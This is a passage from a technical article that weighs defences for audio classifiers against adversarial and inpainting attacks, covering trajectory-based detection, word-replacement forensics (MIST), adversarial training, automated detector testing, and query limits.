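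However, the test may overstate how well TRAIT detects attacks. DeepSpeech 2 was trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, while the SMACK examples were made from Common Voice recordings. If Gao and colleagues also set the 1% threshold on LibriSpeech, TRAIT may partly have detected the change of dataset. It may also have reacted to synthetic speech in general. The paper does not report results for untouched Common Voice recordings or for speech from SMACK's generator without an attack. Those results would show how much of the 95.74% depends on the attack itself.

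Even if the actual false-rejection rate is 1%, that is high for a large service. If one upload in a thousand is an attack, then 100,000 uploads contain 100 attacks, of which TRAIT would catch about 96. It would also flag 999 ordinary recordings, so only about one in eleven flagged recordings would be an attack.

Gao and colleagues tested TRAIT against an attacker who knew about it, but only on images. The attacker had all the saved copies and tried to match the original picture's sequence of losses. Requiring a strict match cut the attack's success rate to 3.3%, and TRAIT still caught 95.20% of the successes. But the attack was a version of the fast gradient sign method, which is weak. An attack with many steps might more often fool the classifier while also matching the losses.

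For music, TRAIT's success probably depends on the notes that fill the gap. If they fool only the final model, TRAIT has something to detect. If they sound enough like jazz to have misled the classifier throughout its training, the sequence may look like that of any jazz clip. Storing the earlier copies would be a minor problem for the genre classifier that MAIA attacked, because its developers trained only a small network around a frozen one and could save just the small network. A developer who downloads a finished classifier usually doesn't get the earlier copies.

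### Finding the replaced words

A defender can also look for the inpainted segment directly, without using the classifier. *Toward Fine-Grained Speech Inpainting Forensics* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) introduces MIST, a dataset for detecting such segments, with about 497,000 altered recordings in six languages. In each recording, a language model chose replacements for one to three words, and a voice-cloning system generated them in the original speaker's voice. The new words average 0.24 seconds, have a 15-millisecond crossfade at each end, and make up 2% to 7% of the recording.

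Detectors trained on entirely fake speech mostly miss these changes. One gave a recording with two replaced words a 0.0001 probability of being fake. Vu and colleagues therefore apply the detector to short windows, moving from coarse to fine:

1. Score half-second windows, a quarter of a second apart, and mark those with a fake score of at least 0.6.
2. Join marked windows into regions, even if up to two unmarked windows lie between them.
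3. Scan each region again with 0.15-second windows, 0.05 seconds apart, and a threshold of 0.7. Trim the region to the windows that pass, or drop it if none do.

Under the main score, a predicted segment is correct if its overlap with a true one is at least half of the total time the two cover. If the fake word runs from 1.50 to 1.75 seconds and the prediction from 1.40 to 1.80, the overlap is 0.25 seconds out of 0.40, or 62.5%, so the prediction is correct. The score balances the share of predictions that are correct against the share of fake words found, and 100% is perfect.

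| Detector inside the method | Score, half overlap required | Score, 30% overlap required | Correct number of fake segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on entirely fake speech | 1.2% | 8.1% | 25.1% |
| Further trained on MIST | 29.2% | 44.8% | 52.8% |

The text of the paper gives 31.4%, but the scores for the six languages average 29.2%. Either way, training on partly fake speech matters far more than the scanning procedure, which raised the score only from 1.0% to 1.2% over a simpler version. The fine scan may also be poorly matched to the detector, because its windows last only 0.15 seconds and Vu and colleagues report that the underlying network needs at least 0.25 seconds of sound to work reliably.

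These averages cover only altered recordings, so the first two scores would not fall if a detector also marked words as fake in genuine recordings. The operators of a service that checks mostly genuine recordings would soon notice these false alarms.

In some respects, music inpainting should be easier to detect than replaced words. In the example on MAIA's project page, 1.2 of the 30 seconds (4%) are new audio. That share is within MIST's range, but each filling is longer than a typical replaced word. GACELA's fillings were also audible to most attentive listeners, so they probably leave traces that a detector could learn. Training data would be easy to produce because researchers can inpaint as many songs as they like and know exactly where the gaps were.

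The bigger difficulty is that studio recordings legitimately contain many splices, samples, loops and synthetic instruments. A detector of artificial sound could therefore flag much of a pop song that had not been attacked. It would need to recognise traces specific to generators, and a new generator or some ordinary processing might cause it to miss them. *Detecting music deepfakes is easy but actually hard* (2024) found that detectors of fully generated music are "not naturally robust to unanticipated audio transformations". Finding an inpainted segment also doesn't prove an attack, because restorers use the same tools to repair damaged recordings.

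### Training on successful attacks

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. For a classifier with weights $\theta$, the usual goal is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the capped noise attack described earlier, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier to give the right answer despite the noise. Kayhan and Yan cite a 2023 study in which Kawa, Plata and Syga trained detectors on perturbed fake speech in this way, and they warn that such defences often work only against the kinds of attack used in training. *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that, with adversarial learning, a system combining several detection tools was more reliable under compression, filtering and background noise. None of this work covers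 regenerated music.

To train against inpainting, a developer would replace $x+\delta$ with a new filling of the gap, which could be slow. The diffusion model described earlier took 84 seconds per filling, so filling a gap in each of the 443 training clips in the filtered GTZAN set would take more than ten hours per pass through the data, before any search for fillings that fool the classifier. GACELA would be a more practical choice. The developer would also have to check that the new notes hadn't changed the genre, or the classifier would learn from wrong labels.

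Automated testing can supply difficult examples for training a detector. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes a system that Resemble AI runs against its own fake-speech detector. The system tries sequences of everyday changes, such as compression, echo and background noise, and discards any that make the words or the speaker hard to recognise. The developers take the sequences that shift the detector's score most, add them to the training data, retrain the detector and run the search again. In one search over eight recordings, about 4,800 altered versions passed the quality check, and the 100 largest shifts all made genuine speech look fake. The paper gives no error rates from before and after retraining, so the benefit is unknown.

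*FoeGlass* reports such figures. It uses a language model to write the text and voice settings for a speech synthesiser. The model then receives the target detector's score, and a warning when new samples are too similar to earlier ones. The researchers ran it against the RawNetLite detector, then trained two detectors on the resulting speech. The table shows how often each one failed to detect ordinary speech from the same synthesiser. The paper labels these figures as accuracy, but they fall as the detectors improve, so they must be error rates.

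| Training | RawNetLite | AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 49.6% | 15.2% |
| Further trained on ordinary synthetic speech | 29.6% | 5.2% |
| Further trained on *FoeGlass* speech | 8.2% | 0.2% |

AASIST improved even though the search had never queried it, so examples that are difficult for one detector can help train another. But the test contained only fake speech, so a detector that labelled everything fake would have made no errors. The researchers also did not repeat the search on the retrained detectors, which would have shown whether new attacks had become harder to find.

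### Limiting queries and hiding scores

Neither measure affects a white-box attacker, who can run the model privately as often as necessary.

Limiting queries and hiding the classifier's scores both make MAIA's black-box version harder to carry out. Its first pass over a 30-second clip takes 61 queries, so a limit of 50 would stop it before it had ranked the half-second chunks. Without scores, the attacker could do little better than pick a gap and try random fillings. If one filling in fifty changes the label, 20 attempts have a 33% chance of success, but if only one in a thousand does, the chance is 2%. Hiding scores therefore gives much more protection to clips that are hard to attack than to easy ones, and it also deprives honest users of useful information.

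A service could also look for series of nearly identical queries, such as those MAIA would produce. It would have to keep a record of past submissions and allow for people who upload several edits of the same song.

A query-free attacker needs to submit only the finished recording, so the defender has no series of queries to limit or recognise, and hiding scores does not help. Torp and colleagues built their attacks entirely on public encoders, and the clips remained largely effective after resampling and further training of one encoder.

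A developer who uses a public encoder can at least measure this risk before release. They can run a published attack on the public version, test their finished system on the resulting audio, and compare its errors with those it makes on recordings the same generator produces without guidance.
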